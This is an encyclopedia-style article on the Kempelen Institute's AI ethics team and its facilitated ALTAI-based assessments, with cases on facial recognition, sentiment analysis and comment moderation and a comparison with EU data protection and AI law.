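# The Kempelen Institute's Ethics and Human Values in Technology team and its AI ethics assessments

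## The team and the ideas behind its assessments

The Ethics and Human Values in Technology team is a research group at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), an independent research institute in Bratislava, Slovakia. Outside pure research, the team mainly runs structured ethics-based assessments, in which the makers of an AI system examine it against ethical principles so that they can change it. A facilitator from the team leads the makers through workshops on whom the system affects, what could go wrong and what they will do about it. The method combines a European questionnaire on trustworthy AI with an older approach to technology design. Most public information about the method comes from the team or its partners.

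### The institute and the team

KInIT wants to be a bridge between academia and industry, and its income now comes mostly from research grants and research for industry. According to KInIT's *2024 Report*, these made up 41.2% and 18.3% of income in 2024, while donations and other basic funding fell from 91.6% in 2021 to 40.5%. This matters a little for reading the assessments, because the team examines the products of companies in a sector that partly funds the institute. At the end of 2024 the institute employed the equivalent of 36.7 full-time researchers and engineers and had 10 doctoral students. Ethics and human values in technology is one of its four research domains, next to language processing, the web and social media, and a "green and secure environment".

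The ethics team dates from the institute's beginnings. In KInIT's interview *Meet Juraj Podroužek*, the team's founder and head recalls that the institute did not want its research and its work with companies to be purely technical, and decided that the best way to prevent this was a separate team drawn from the social sciences and humanities. At first, Podroužek and Mária Bieliková, the computer scientist who founded and directs KInIT, did most of the work on ethics. Matúš Mesarčík joined later and took on regulation and law. Podroužek wanted the team's members to work inside the groups that build AI, both at KInIT and at companies, rather than be "philosophers sitting in the corner criticising everyone else".

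In the second half of 2026, KInIT listed ten people on the team: Podroužek, two specialists in ethics and law (Mesarčík and Sára Soľárová), two ethics specialists (Katarína Marcinčinová and Adrián Gavorník), a researcher (Daniela Vacek), a doctoral student, an intern and two volunteers. The earliest date on the list of former members is December 2020, when Tomáš Gál joined as an ethics consultant for a little over a year.

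Podroužek has a PhD in philosophy and did research in semantics and analytic philosophy. He then spent more than a decade in analytical and managerial roles in the technology industry before returning to research, according to KInIT. Both careers seem to have influenced the method, judging by how he talks about it. He says the hardest part of the work is finding a common language, so that philosophers and lawyers understand what matters to computer scientists and vice versa. When he explains to a company what it will receive at the end, he compares it to the register of security or business risks that managers already keep.

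He was also a member of the Slovak Committee on the Ethics and Regulation of AI, a body set up by a government ministry, from 2020 to 2025. From 2024 to 2026 he chaired the trustworthy-AI committee of the AI Awards, a Slovak prize for responsible AI. The prize began in 2024 as a partnership with the same ministry committee and with Hopero, an innovation hub that KInIT coordinates. Slovakia's AI ethics circle is small, so it is hard to find a judgement of the team's work there by people who have no connection with it.

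### The gap between principles and practice

Suppose a bank tells its developers that a model for scoring loan applications has to be fair. The developers still do not know whether to change the training data, the cut-off score or the way rejected applicants can appeal, and people who all care about fairness may disagree about each of these. Researchers call this the gap between principles and practice, and it is the problem the team set out to solve. *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues, 2022), the position paper that sets out the team's method, describes many guidelines in the field but a considerable distance between their principles and what AI teams end up doing.

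KInIT's *Záverečná výskumná správa o modelovaní morálnej citlivosti tvorcov systémov AI* (2026), the final report of a project on the makers of AI systems, refines the team's earlier diagnosis by treating the abstractness of principles as only part of the problem. To apply a principle, a developer must be able to recognise that a situation is morally relevant, interpret it correctly, see whom it affects, foresee possible consequences and justify what should be done. The principle itself does not provide these abilities. If that is right, a better-written list of principles would not solve the problem.

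Researchers disagree about what causes the gap between ethical principles and practice. Some share the team's view that practitioners lack awareness or practical wisdom, while others blame organisations, where a company can adopt an ethical commitment without changing its priorities. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) doubt that "gap" is the right description. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, in law enforcement, business, research and survivor support. Many held real ethical commitments, so indifference could not explain much. Whether they recognised something as an ethical problem that needed action depended on their profession, their role and the institution around them.

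Do-Ngoc and Carmel add that ethical choices often look like technical ones. Some developers treat certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Whoever picks the indicators is deciding who may come under suspicion, perhaps without recognizing this as an ethical choice.

Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot settle how AI companies in general behave, but the argument still raises a problem for any method built on workshops. Do-Ngoc and Carmel follow a concern through four moments: people perceive it, judge how much it matters, act on it as far as their position allows, and build it (or fail to build it) into the system and the rules around it. A workshop can plausibly help with the first two, but the last two depend on budgets, authority and customers, which a facilitator does not control.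 Podroužek told KInIT that people from sales, and sometimes the company's leadership, take part alongside the developers, which partly addresses the problem by including at least some of the people with authority.

### The European guidelines and ALTAI

The principles themselves come from the European Union. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, created the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members. In April 2019 the group presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, after a public consultation on a first draft that drew more than 500 comments. Trustworthy AI, in the group's definition, is lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) gives seven requirements that a system should meet, here with a short gloss on each:

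1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and humans keep proper oversight of the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, and there is a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the organisation respects privacy and looks after the quality of its data and the access to it.
4. Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and they can get an explanation of its decisions.
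5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, regardless of disability.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits all human beings, including future generations, and its makers consider its effects on society and the environment.
7. Accountability: someone is responsible for the system and its outcomes, auditors can examine it, and there is adequate redress.

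Gavornik and colleagues give this list incorrectly. They leave out privacy and data governance, and reach seven by counting diversity separately from non-discrimination and fairness. This is only a slip, since they include privacy and data governance among the seven later in the same paper.

The guidelines came with a first list of questions for checking a system against the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), more than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of this list, and the expert group presented the revised version, ALTAI, in July 2020. ALTAI has a section for each requirement and more than a hundred questions in all, and is available as a document and a web tool.

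An organisation fills in ALTAI itself. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends having a mixed group do this, including developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, procurement officers and the staff who will work with the system. Some questions only require the organisation to describe the system. The answers to others feed into recommendations, and in a few places the organisation grades its own compliance. The web tool then draws a diagram of how well the organisation thinks the system meets the seven requirements, and lists recommendations. The experts expressly decline to guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the requirements.

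Independent reviewers Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) found ALTAI's scoring hard to follow. In *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, they point out that users cannot see how much each question counts towards the result or how the tool handles free-text answers. They also note that ALTAI advises organisations to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights beforehand, but skipping this step or doing it badly has little effect on the result.

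The KInIT team instead complains that the questions and the advice are too general. One question begins "Did you consider the privacy and data protection implications" and covers all the data that a system collects, generates or processes in its life. A team could honestly answer yes after a single meeting. One of the recommendations that Gavornik and colleagues quote is "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system", which the developers of the loan model already knew they should do.

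Engineers outside the team had similar problems with ALTAI. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) applies the list to a driver-assistance system. It finds the list largely applicable, but says the parts on wider societal and environmental issues are too broad for a company that supplies one component of a car. A supplier also needs to work with carmakers and other suppliers to answer some questions, such as how to stop drivers from relying too much on automation. The study recommends versions of ALTAI for particular domains, much as separate standards have developed from the general safety standard IEC 61508.

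KInIT instead keeps the general questions and adds a facilitator, who works out with a system's makers what the questions mean for that system. A questionnaire for cars needs no outsider to run it, but hospitals and banks would each need their own version. A facilitator can work across industries, but the results depend a good deal on that person's skill, and two facilitators may identify different risks in the same system. Both approaches are consistent with the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which leaves organisations free to pick the elements they need and add their own.

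### Value-sensitive design

The method's other source is value-sensitive design, which researchers have been developing since the mid-1990s, before the guidelines existed. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) describe it as a principled and systematic way to account for human values throughout the design process. They define a value as anything that matters to people in how they live, and they give most weight to moral concerns. They want designers to judge a system by such values just as they judge it by reliability or efficiency.

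Designers who follow the approach move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, they work out what a value means. Informed consent on the web breaks down into disclosure and comprehension ("informed") and voluntariness, competence and agreement ("consent"). In an empirical investigation, they study the people concerned through interviews, surveys or other social science methods. For example, researchers interviewed adults in the United States, and later in Sweden, about web cameras in a public plaza. In a technical investigation, they analyse an existing system or design a new one. Employees at a large software company, for instance, worried about their reputation, so the designers of its internal knowledge base let them post anonymously.

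The approach also requires designers to consider more people. These include both direct stakeholders, who interact with the system, and indirect stakeholders, who rarely or never do but are still affected by it. In one project, on a phone app for public transport passengers, the analysis identified bus drivers as an important group of indirect stakeholders. Gavornik and colleagues define direct stakeholders slightly differently, as everyone who designs, uses or manages a system, so developers and their managers are included too.

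The main things the team takes from value-sensitive design are this stakeholder analysis and the conviction that values belong in the design process. It takes the seven requirements and the questions from ALTAI, and uses them to start a discussion. Podroužek wanted to avoid having a company fill in a list and ethicists then announce what it got right and wrong. The team supplements ALTAI with the stakeholder analysis, a map of data flows, and a risk matrix with countermeasures. The 2022 paper, whose authors include both of the team's specialists in ethics and law, matches each addition with duties under the EU's data protection law and its then-proposed regulation on artificial intelligence, the AI Act.

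Combining value-sensitive design with ALTAI weakens it in two ways. Finding out which values are at stake is normally part of the work, but a team that starts from ALTAI has seven headings before it has met anyone. The headings save time and are broad enough to hold most concerns, but they may steer people towards worries that fit under them. The empirical investigation also shrinks, which would seem to me the more serious loss if the method had no other safeguards.

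As Podroužek describes the workshops, the participants come from the company and from KInIT. Such a workshop would consider bus drivers without including them. The participants could guess what a driver might object to, but they would have to ask drivers to find out. Much of this would be excusable under Friedman and colleagues' motto, "progress, not perfection", and few small companies could pay for a full round of interviews. Still, the harms on the final list depend on what the participants can imagine.

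Partly for this reason, the team aims to strengthen the participants' moral sensitivity as well as to list risks. Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral problem and to understand why. In the 2024 conference paper *Fostering Ethical Sensitivity in AI Practitioners Through Ethics-based Assessment*, Gavornik and Podroužek argue that the workshops can foster this ability, but concede that the field still needs consistent ways to measure whether they do.

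## How an assessment is carried out

At Xolution, a company whose software automates business processes, the team held six meetings between January and May, according to KInIT's *Xolution*. Seven people from the company and three KInIT facilitators took part. Gavornik and colleagues' 2022 position paper and Podroužek's interview with KInIT describe the procedure more generally. Participants first agree on the purpose of the assessment, then map the people and data involved, discuss the ALTAI questions, score the risks and choose countermeasures.

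### Agreeing on the purpose and the participants

A company that asks for an ethics assessment may expect a code of conduct or a certificate. In the initial meetings, the facilitators explain that the company will get long discussions of ethical, social and legal risks, and probably a list of those risks at the end. Podroužek told KInIT that the team now puts a lot of energy into this explanation and has to clear up expectations "to this day". The misunderstanding matters because people who think they are being tested are unlikely to volunteer their product's weaknesses.

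The company also has to decide whom to send. A developer may know where the model fails, while a salesperson knows what customers think they are buying. Xolution sent its chief executive, chief technology officer, AI team lead, solutions architect, a senior developer, a senior researcher and a tester. The seven varied widely in seniority, but six had technical jobs and nobody came from sales or customer support.

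Having the chief executive present helps when a countermeasure costs money, but it may also keep a tester from criticising the product. Gavornik and colleagues give no advice on this, so the facilitator presumably has to notice when someone has stopped talking.

### Mapping the people affected

The participants begin by listing direct and indirect stakeholders. ALTAI distinguishes only between end users, "subjects" and society, which Gavornik and colleagues find too coarse. The participants then place each group on a matrix according to how much foreseeable benefit or harm the system brings to the group, and how aware of that benefit or harm, or how sensitive to it, the group is.

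Their published example is a sentiment analysis tool, which judges the emotional tone of text to help moderate social media content. The matrix shows direct stakeholders in blue and indirect ones in yellow, and sorts them into four segments for communication. Its two scales can show differences that a plain list of stakeholders would not. For example, the tool may strongly affect both a moderator who uses it every day and a user whose joke it rates as hostile, but the user probably does not know that it exists and so cannot object to it.

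Gavornik and colleagues expect the matrix to show which groups are most vulnerable. They also want the company to see whom its countermeasures will affect, since a fix for one group can burden another, and to plan how to communicate with each segment.

The second scale combines awareness and sensitivity, but a child may be barely aware of a system and very vulnerable to it. One participant could therefore place the child at the bottom of the scale and another at the top, and both would be following the instructions. The facilitator has to decide what the scale measures before participants place any groups.

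### Mapping the data

Next, the participants map how data moves through the system and which stakeholders it concerns. Gavornik and colleagues suggest using tools such as the Open Data Institute's Data Ecosystem Map and noting whether each data source is reliable, appropriate and fairly used. The participants can add an analysis of how processing the data affects individual rights. The map should reveal specific problems that ALTAI's broad privacy question often misses.

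To draw the map, a company must name its sources, and some may turn out to be hard to defend. Views of a source can also change: Gavornik and colleagues give the example of public data crawled from the internet, which stakeholders might have accepted a few years ago but might not accept now. A map can therefore be technically accurate and still rest on an outdated judgement of what is fair. The company must also decide how far back to trace its data. If it builds on another supplier's model, the most troubling source may be missing from the map.

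### Discussing the questions

The participants then work through the ALTAI questions. A facilitator presents each topic, explains why it matters and gives concrete examples of how it might arise in this system. The participants are supposed to build the arguments themselves. Some questions are ambiguous, and some requirements conflict. For example, detailed logs of user activity make a system easier to audit but intrude on privacy. Gavornik and colleagues want outside facilitators partly for these cases, because a company working alone could choose the interpretation that requires the least change.

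Podroužek told KInIT that the team's workshops at first dealt a lot with concepts such as fairness, justice and human dignity. The team found that some groups could discuss the theory in depth, but others could not absorb it. With groups that struggle with theory, the facilitators now stay close to real situations. They have also added brainstorming exercises and interactive boards, and they try to judge in each workshop when to move from theory to practice.

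This probably makes for better workshops, but a vivid example can also narrow the discussion. A group that has just heard about a biased hiring tool may look for bias and overlook duller problems. Assessments also become harder to compare, since two companies with similar products may have had quite different conversations.

A facilitator from the team goes through the ALTAI questions with the client, because Podroužek wants participants to learn to think this way themselves and notice problems later, when no facilitator is present. A client could fill in a form without learning to do that.

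### Scoring the risks

ALTAI does not rank its recommendations by priority. To turn the discussion into a plan, the participants enter each risk in a matrix. They record the stakeholders the risk affects most, its likelihood and impact on a scale from 1 to 5, the type of action the organisation could take, and a countermeasure. Gavornik and colleagues print three rows from a matrix for a facial recognition system. They do not multiply the scores, so the products below are an addition to their table.

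| Risk | Most affected | Likelihood | Impact | Product (added) | Action category | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced recognition: people must undergo biometric identification, without exceptions | People captured by the system, informed or not | 5 | 4 | 20 | Influence | Best-practice guidelines for integrators, such as separate entrances for conventional access |
| Lack of awareness: people do not know the purpose of facial recognition in a given space | People captured by the system, informed or not; society | 4 | 4 | 16 | Act | Tell people before they enter, and explain what to expect before they opt in |
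| Over-reliance: people trust the machine's decisions too much | Operators; third-party integrators | 4 | 3 | 12 | Influence | Courses for operators and partners on edge cases; guidelines on accuracy in specific uses |

The action category records what kind of action is open to the organisation, not how urgent the risk is. Forced recognition has the highest product, 20, but gets "Influence", as does a risk scoring 12, while one scoring 16 gets "Act". Forced recognition probably gets "Influence" because the software supplier does not control the building's doors. An integrator installs the system there, and the supplier can only urge the integrator to keep another entrance open.

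Somebody else can therefore ignore the countermeasure for the worst of the three risks. A company that sorted its matrix by score alone would miss this. The company could try to gain more control, for instance by making a separate entrance a condition of the sale. The line between "Act" and "Influence" is also unclear, since telling people about the cameras before they enter would seem to need the integrator's cooperation too. Gavornik and colleagues do not define the two categories any further.

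The over-reliance row has a different weakness. It lists operators and integrators as the most affected, but if a guard wrongly stops someone because the machine reported a match, the person stopped is affected more. Other rows of the full matrix may cover this. Still, a group of makers could easily make this mistake because they know operators and integrators as customers.

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a nuisance that is certain to happen (5 × 1) the same score as an unlikely disaster (1 × 5), though few people would rank them together. The scores also do not show how many people a risk affects. The team has since addressed this, at least in its teaching. KInIT's *ESSAI 2025* (2025), the outline of a summer school course, gives each risk a likelihood, a severity and an exposure, and requires someone in a suitable role to carry out each countermeasure.

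### Handing over the register

The company receives a risk register that it can keep using. In one project, described in KInIT's *Seesame*, the client planned to move the resulting tasks into its product backlog, the list from which developers take their work. This is sensible because developers already look there. A register in a separate document would need an owner and a review date, or people would soon forget it.

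The countermeasures may still be untested by then. After the Xolution workshops, KInIT said the next step was to concentrate on the most imminent risks and validate the proposed countermeasures. The register can also become outdated, because a company may retrain its model or start selling to a different kind of customer. Gavornik and colleagues therefore describe an assessment as a continuous dialogue through development and deployment. This dialogue takes time, however, which the company has to find itself after the last workshop.

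### The people who are not in the room

The most prominent indirect stakeholders on Xolution's list included end users' relatives and clients' competitors, but neither group took part in the workshops. Gavornik and colleagues acknowledge that involving some of the most affected stakeholders directly is a general challenge, and that the team still has to develop specific practices for engaging them. The communication segments in the stakeholder matrix do not solve this problem, since a company can inform people about a system without consulting them.

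Value-sensitive design would fill the gap with an empirical investigation. For the facial recognition system, a researcher could stand at the entrance and ask visitors whether they had noticed the sign and felt free to use the other door. The likelihood score of 4 in the "lack of awareness" row would then be based on evidence rather than a guess.

Cost is one obstacle, but companies may also not want outsiders to see an unfinished product, and some groups have no obvious representative. Still, the stakeholder matrix already shows that a small effort would help most among groups with high impact and low awareness. Even ten interviews with these groups before the scoring session could change the scores.

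Russo Botero and Scott (2025) make the same demand in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, calling for "active and impactful" participation in the rights assessments that the EU's AI Act introduces.

### The fit with European law

Gavornik and colleagues match their additions with legal duties, including the data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organisation must carry one out before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Gavornik and colleagues had only the 2021 draft of the AI Act to work from. The final Act keeps most of the article numbers they cite, but it moves post-market monitoring from Article 61 to Article 72 and adds a new Article 27 on fundamental rights.

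| Part of the assessment | Closest duty in the GDPR | Closest duties in the AI Act, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder matrix | Seeking the views of the people concerned, Article 35(9) | Naming the groups likely to be affected, Article 27; post-market monitoring, Article 72 |
| Data map | Describing the processing, Article 35(7)(a) | Data governance, Article 10 |
| Risk matrix | Assessing risks and planning measures, Article 35(7)(c) and (d) | Risk management, Article 9; human oversight, Article 14; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, Article 15 |

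The match with the GDPR is good but incomplete. Article 35 also requires an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which none of the team's three additions covers. A company could produce an excellent risk matrix for face recognition at an office door without asking whether a key card would be enough. Gavornik and colleagues also write that the GDPR requires collecting people's views, but Article 35(9) requires this only "where appropriate".

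The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market, and in many cases the provider carries it out itself. Gavornik and colleagues list an assessment of risks to data subjects' rights as part of the conformity assessment. This seems to be a slip, since the wording comes from the GDPR's list. The Act addresses risks to fundamental rights mainly through risk management under Article 9.

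The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is closest in aim to the team's work, but KInIT's workshops are mainly for makers, while Article 27 applies to certain deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. These are public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants would have to do an assessment, but the company that sold it the model would not. Work done with a maker may still be useful to deployers, because Article 27 allows them, in similar cases, to rely on an impact assessment that the provider has already carried out.

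None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendment, as published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets deployers reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment in the new rights assessment. It instructs the EU's AI Office to prepare a template questionnaire for organisations to fill in.

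Many of them will need help with it. In 2025 FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, found from interviews with providers, deployers and experts that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. A KInIT register could be useful preparation, but it carries no special legal weight. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the law presumes compliance only for systems that follow harmonised standards, and only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then.

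### A rights assessment in practice

One aim of the project described in KInIT's *SensAI* was to extend fundamental rights impact assessments to automated machine learning (AutoML) tools, which select, tune and train models for users who may know little about machine learning. The team tried its own assessment on the AutoML component of ALFIE, a European research project. KInIT leads the work on two other parts of the ALFIE platform, so it was assessing a product it helps to build.

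KInIT's *Výskumná správa o posúdení dopadu ALFIE Automl systému na ľudské práva* (2026), a research report in Slovak, presents the results of the component's human rights impact assessment. The assessors used HRESIA, a method by the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero. They answered a long set of questions about the system, its data and the people it might affect, then scored the four rights that seemed most at risk for likelihood and severity. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with the share of people exposed. Severity combines how badly the harm restricts a right with how hard it is to undo. The method combines scores using fixed tables rather than multiplication. For example, a probability of 3 and an exposure of 2 give 5, not 6.

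The overall impact was rated high for private life and data protection, and medium for human dignity and non-discrimination. Users upload their own datasets to the AutoML platform, which does not detect personal data before training begins. No one had carried out a data protection impact assessment for the platform, although one existed for a driver-monitoring system among ALFIE's applications.

The assessors rated the restriction of the right to non-discrimination as medium because it depends on how people use the resulting model, but added that it would be high or very high in every known ALFIE application. Under the same tables, a rating of "high" would have made the overall impact high as well, so the result depended largely on whether the assessors were scoring the general tool or its known uses.

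This assessment relied on project documents, interviews with researchers developing the component, and the assessors' judgement. As in the workshops, the people whose data might end up in a model did not take part. KInIT acknowledges that the method leaves room for subjectivity, and that the privacy scores were probably high partly because the assessors lacked precise information about how the system handles personal data.

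Its advice to makers of AutoML tools is nonetheless specific. They should check for bias in every training run instead of making the check optional, and scan uploaded data for personal information and warn the user if they find any. They should also assess risks during development, because a flaw in the tool passes into every system built with it.

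## Assessments of real systems and what they found

KInIT has described assessments for several companies and for its own research, mostly in short project summaries that give more detail on the process than on the results. The facial recognition work is the best documented, because the team also wrote an academic paper about it. An audit of YouTube is the only case below in which the researchers published the steps they took in response to the assessment.

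### Facial recognition at Innovatrics

Innovatrics is a Slovak biometrics company. Customers use its SmartFace platform to identify people instantly for access control, surveillance and video investigation. According to KInIT's *Innovatrics*, the ethics team held a series of workshops with employees involved in various stages of SmartFace's development. The project team was Podroužek, Mesarčík and Gavorník, who was then a research intern. They used ALTAI to look for harms to the main stakeholder groups, and focused on transparency, people's awareness of the system and human dignity.

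KInIT does not list the problems the assessments found. In *Data ethicist Juraj Podroužek* (2022), an interview in Innovatrics' own publication, Podroužek said that an assessment of "one of the facial recognition systems" had identified more than 30 moral and societal problems. He did not name the system, but it was probably SmartFace. He thought biometrics most affected privacy and autonomy, for example when people object to biometric identification and need an alternative. He also mentioned transparency, and accuracy across different groups of people. The three risks for a facial recognition system in the team's 2022 position paper may come from the same list, but most of the list remains unpublished.

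KInIT does not give the number of participants or meetings and reports no change to SmartFace. Peter Martis, Innovatrics' head of global sales, said that people who encounter the technology need to understand why it is there, what its benefits are and what to do if they feel uncomfortable. These aims are sensible, but Innovatrics could pursue all of them without changing the software.

### Open and semi-open public spaces

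In *Reconsidering the regulation of facial recognition in public spaces* (2022), Solarova, Podroužek and three other KInIT researchers argue against a general ban. They compare four uses: checking identities at airports, letting people into office buildings, checking visitors at stadiums, and monitoring passers-by on open streets.

They call a street or square an open public space, because the public can enter "without further specific social selection". Semi-open public spaces, such as airports, office buildings and stadiums, may be privately or state owned, and people may expect to identify themselves before they go in. People can see where such a space begins, the owner has a fairly good idea who will come, and there is room for a second entrance.

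The authors then rate how well four countermeasures would work in each place. Airports, offices and stadiums get identical ratings.

| Risk | Countermeasure | Airports, offices, stadiums | Open streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do not know what the system is for | Tell people before they enter, and explain what to expect before they opt in | Good | Poor |
| People have no choice but to undergo facial recognition | Separate entrances with conventional checks | Good | Poor |
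| The operator stores data and uses it for other purposes | Shorter storage and detailed logs of processing | Good | Good |
| Facial recognition undermines autonomy and the right to be heard | Offer it as an alternative to traditional identification, not a complete substitute | Good | Poor |

The proposals for each place are more specific. An airport could delete passengers' data after take-off. An office could immediately erase the data of anyone it turns away. A stadium could store images only of people on its blacklist, and keep its system off the internet. For streets, the authors can suggest little more than a smartphone notification before recognition happens, and they doubt that street monitoring is worth it. In Cologne, where cameras analysed thousands of people a day, less than 0.1% of the recorded material had value as evidence.

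The ratings are the authors' own judgements, with no stated criteria for "Good" or "Poor". "Good" seems to mean that somebody could apply the countermeasure in such a place, not that anybody is expected to. The team's position paper also recommends separate entrances, but classes them as something the supplier can only influence. The storage rule has a similar weakness. An operator can set a short deletion period as easily on a street as in an office, but passers-by cannot check that the operator keeps to it.

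The three semi-open spaces also differ more than their identical ratings suggest, because an employee can hardly stay away from the office the way a football fan can stay away from a match. Solarova and colleagues recognise this kind of pressure at airports, where travellers may fear that refusing will look suspicious, and they want the alternative to have equal standing.

At stadiums, a separate entrance without cameras may defeat the purpose of facial recognition, because a man banned for fighting could use it. The paper makes the same objection about streets. Stewards would have to check names against the blacklist at that entrance, and if they can do that reliably, facial recognition mainly saves time.

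### The argument over a ban

The paper responded to a strong campaign for a ban. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee data protection in the EU, called for a general ban on AI that recognises human features in publicly accessible spaces. As Solarova and colleagues recount, the European Parliament then backed a ban in a non-binding resolution, and organisations such as European Digital Rights also supported one.

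Supporters of a ban believe facial recognition in public violates fundamental rights. People cannot avoid the cameras, so their consent means little, and those who expect to be identified may stay away from protests. Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. Solarova and colleagues themselves cite a finding from Brazil that 90.5% of the people arrested through facial recognition were black. A ban would also be easier to enforce, because an inspector would only need to find a working system to establish a violation. Under conditional rules, the inspector would also have to check signs, entrances and deletion logs.

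Solarova and colleagues accept that these concerns are legitimate but say their importance depends on how the technology is used. They consider a ban reasonable only when a technology by its nature creates untenable risks that no countermeasure can balance. They add that EU data protection law already restricts biometric identification, often by requiring explicit consent. They also fear that a ban would discourage new approaches and stop affected groups from discussing how to combine innovation with moral requirements. This last argument is weak because the campaign for a ban was itself a public discussion of what the technology should be allowed to do.

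Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge facial recognition by a well-run installation or by what operators will typically do. The two sides disagree less about its use on streets. Podroužek told Innovatrics that mass surveillance should be a red line because it is inherently incompatible with privacy. The paper's own test and ratings support that view, but the paper asks only for different rules on streets, not a ban.

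*Your face is not new to me*, an article on police use of facial recognition, also supports weighing risks case by case, with a ban as a last resort. The public seems warier. In a survey by the EU's fundamental rights agency, cited in KInIT's *E-tika podcast*, 27% of Slovaks were willing to share a facial image with public authorities for identification, and only 10% with private companies. Private companies own many offices and stadiums, so visitors who expect to show a pass there may still object to a face scan.

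The authors declare that Innovatrics, a developer of facial recognition technology, is a partner of KInIT, but they do not mention that the team had worked with the company on assessing SmartFace. Innovatrics published its interview with Podroužek, which includes the airport argument, on 30 March 2022, and the journal received the paper the next day. The authors were arguing against a rule that could have reduced a partner's business, and readers have to take their ratings largely on trust. This does not make the argument wrong, and working with a supplier probably taught the authors a good deal about these systems.

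### What the AI Act laid down

The Act, adopted in 2024, contains no general ban. Article 5 prohibits law enforcement from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with three groups of exceptions:

- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
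- finding suspects in certain serious crimes

Even then, national law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. The prohibition has applied since February 2025.

Other remote biometric identification is generally high-risk, including searches of recorded footage. This category excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as face unlock in a banking app. Zulehner (2024) concludes that most facial recognition is high-risk and is therefore subject to technical requirements, a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use, and a right to an explanation of decisions. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. When they do, only certain deployers will have to carry out the impact assessment, and a private football club may not be one of them.

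Solarova and colleagues got a law without a general ban, but legislators did not adopt their distinction. The Act counts a place as publicly accessible even if visitors need a ticket, and its recitals name stadiums and airports alongside roads and squares. It excludes only places such as offices reserved for staff. The rules depend most on who uses the system and when. Police who scan faces live at a stadium gate come under the same prohibition as police on a street, while a club that does so at the same gate has to meet the high-risk rules and data protection law. The legal article *Facial recognition technology* criticises the prohibition as too general and argues that more detailed protection of biometric data would have been better.

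### Sentiment analysis at Seesame

The PR agency Seesame worked with KInIT's language researchers on sentiment analysis tools for social media conversations. In July 2022, KInIT published an account of its ethics assessment of one of these tools. The assessment was less independent because KInIT's own staff had helped build the tool, but people who could change it were present.

Researchers from Seesame and KInIT mapped the direct and indirect stakeholders and discussed what could go wrong when the tool analyses real users' data on platforms such as Facebook. They found risks in explainability, accuracy and human autonomy, and worked out how to reduce them. KInIT gives no examples of these risks, but one might be that the tool reads sarcasm as praise and an agency advises its client on that basis.

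Juraj Caránek of Seesame said that the company now thought about how software could affect people's lives, for example if such data leaked. KInIT has not published the tasks meant for the product backlog or reported whether anyone completed them. Its account also omits the number of workshops and participants.

### Comment moderation at Elv.ai

Elv.ai combines AI with human moderators to remove hate speech, disinformation and offensive language from discussions on its customers' social media pages. Its investors include a fund that seeks social impact as well as financial return, according to Tech.eu's *Elv.ai secures €500K to battle misinformation and hate speech online* (2024).

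KInIT's *ELV.AI* describes six meetings attended by seven people from Elv.ai and four facilitators. The meetings took place between April and September, probably in 2024 or earlier. The participants included the chief executive and the heads of technology, marketing and sales. One Elv.ai employee also helped the facilitators prepare each session.

The company had already raised some concerns before the assessment, including censorship, data privacy, unfair classification of users and excessive trust in the AI's decisions. This makes it possible to see roughly what the workshops added. All four concerns reappear in some form among the findings, but the findings also include:

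- the processing of data from minors
- risks from custom blacklists, the lists of terms that a customer can add
- the lack of a clear definition of fairness
- language bias and unrepresentative data
- harm to the well-being of the annotators, whom the company calls "elfs"

Most of the risks concerned technical robustness, transparency, and privacy. KInIT does not explain the problem with blacklists, but a public body could presumably use one to hide comments that mention a critic. The participants also debated how to balance freedom of speech against the audience's right to be protected from misinformation, but KInIT does not report what they concluded.

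The stakeholder analysis found that managers and annotators were highly affected by the system and well aware of it. Clients, page moderators and social media users were also highly affected but had low awareness of the impact. This is more surprising for clients than for ordinary users, because clients pay for the system. The low awareness fits another finding, that people only partly know what the system can do.

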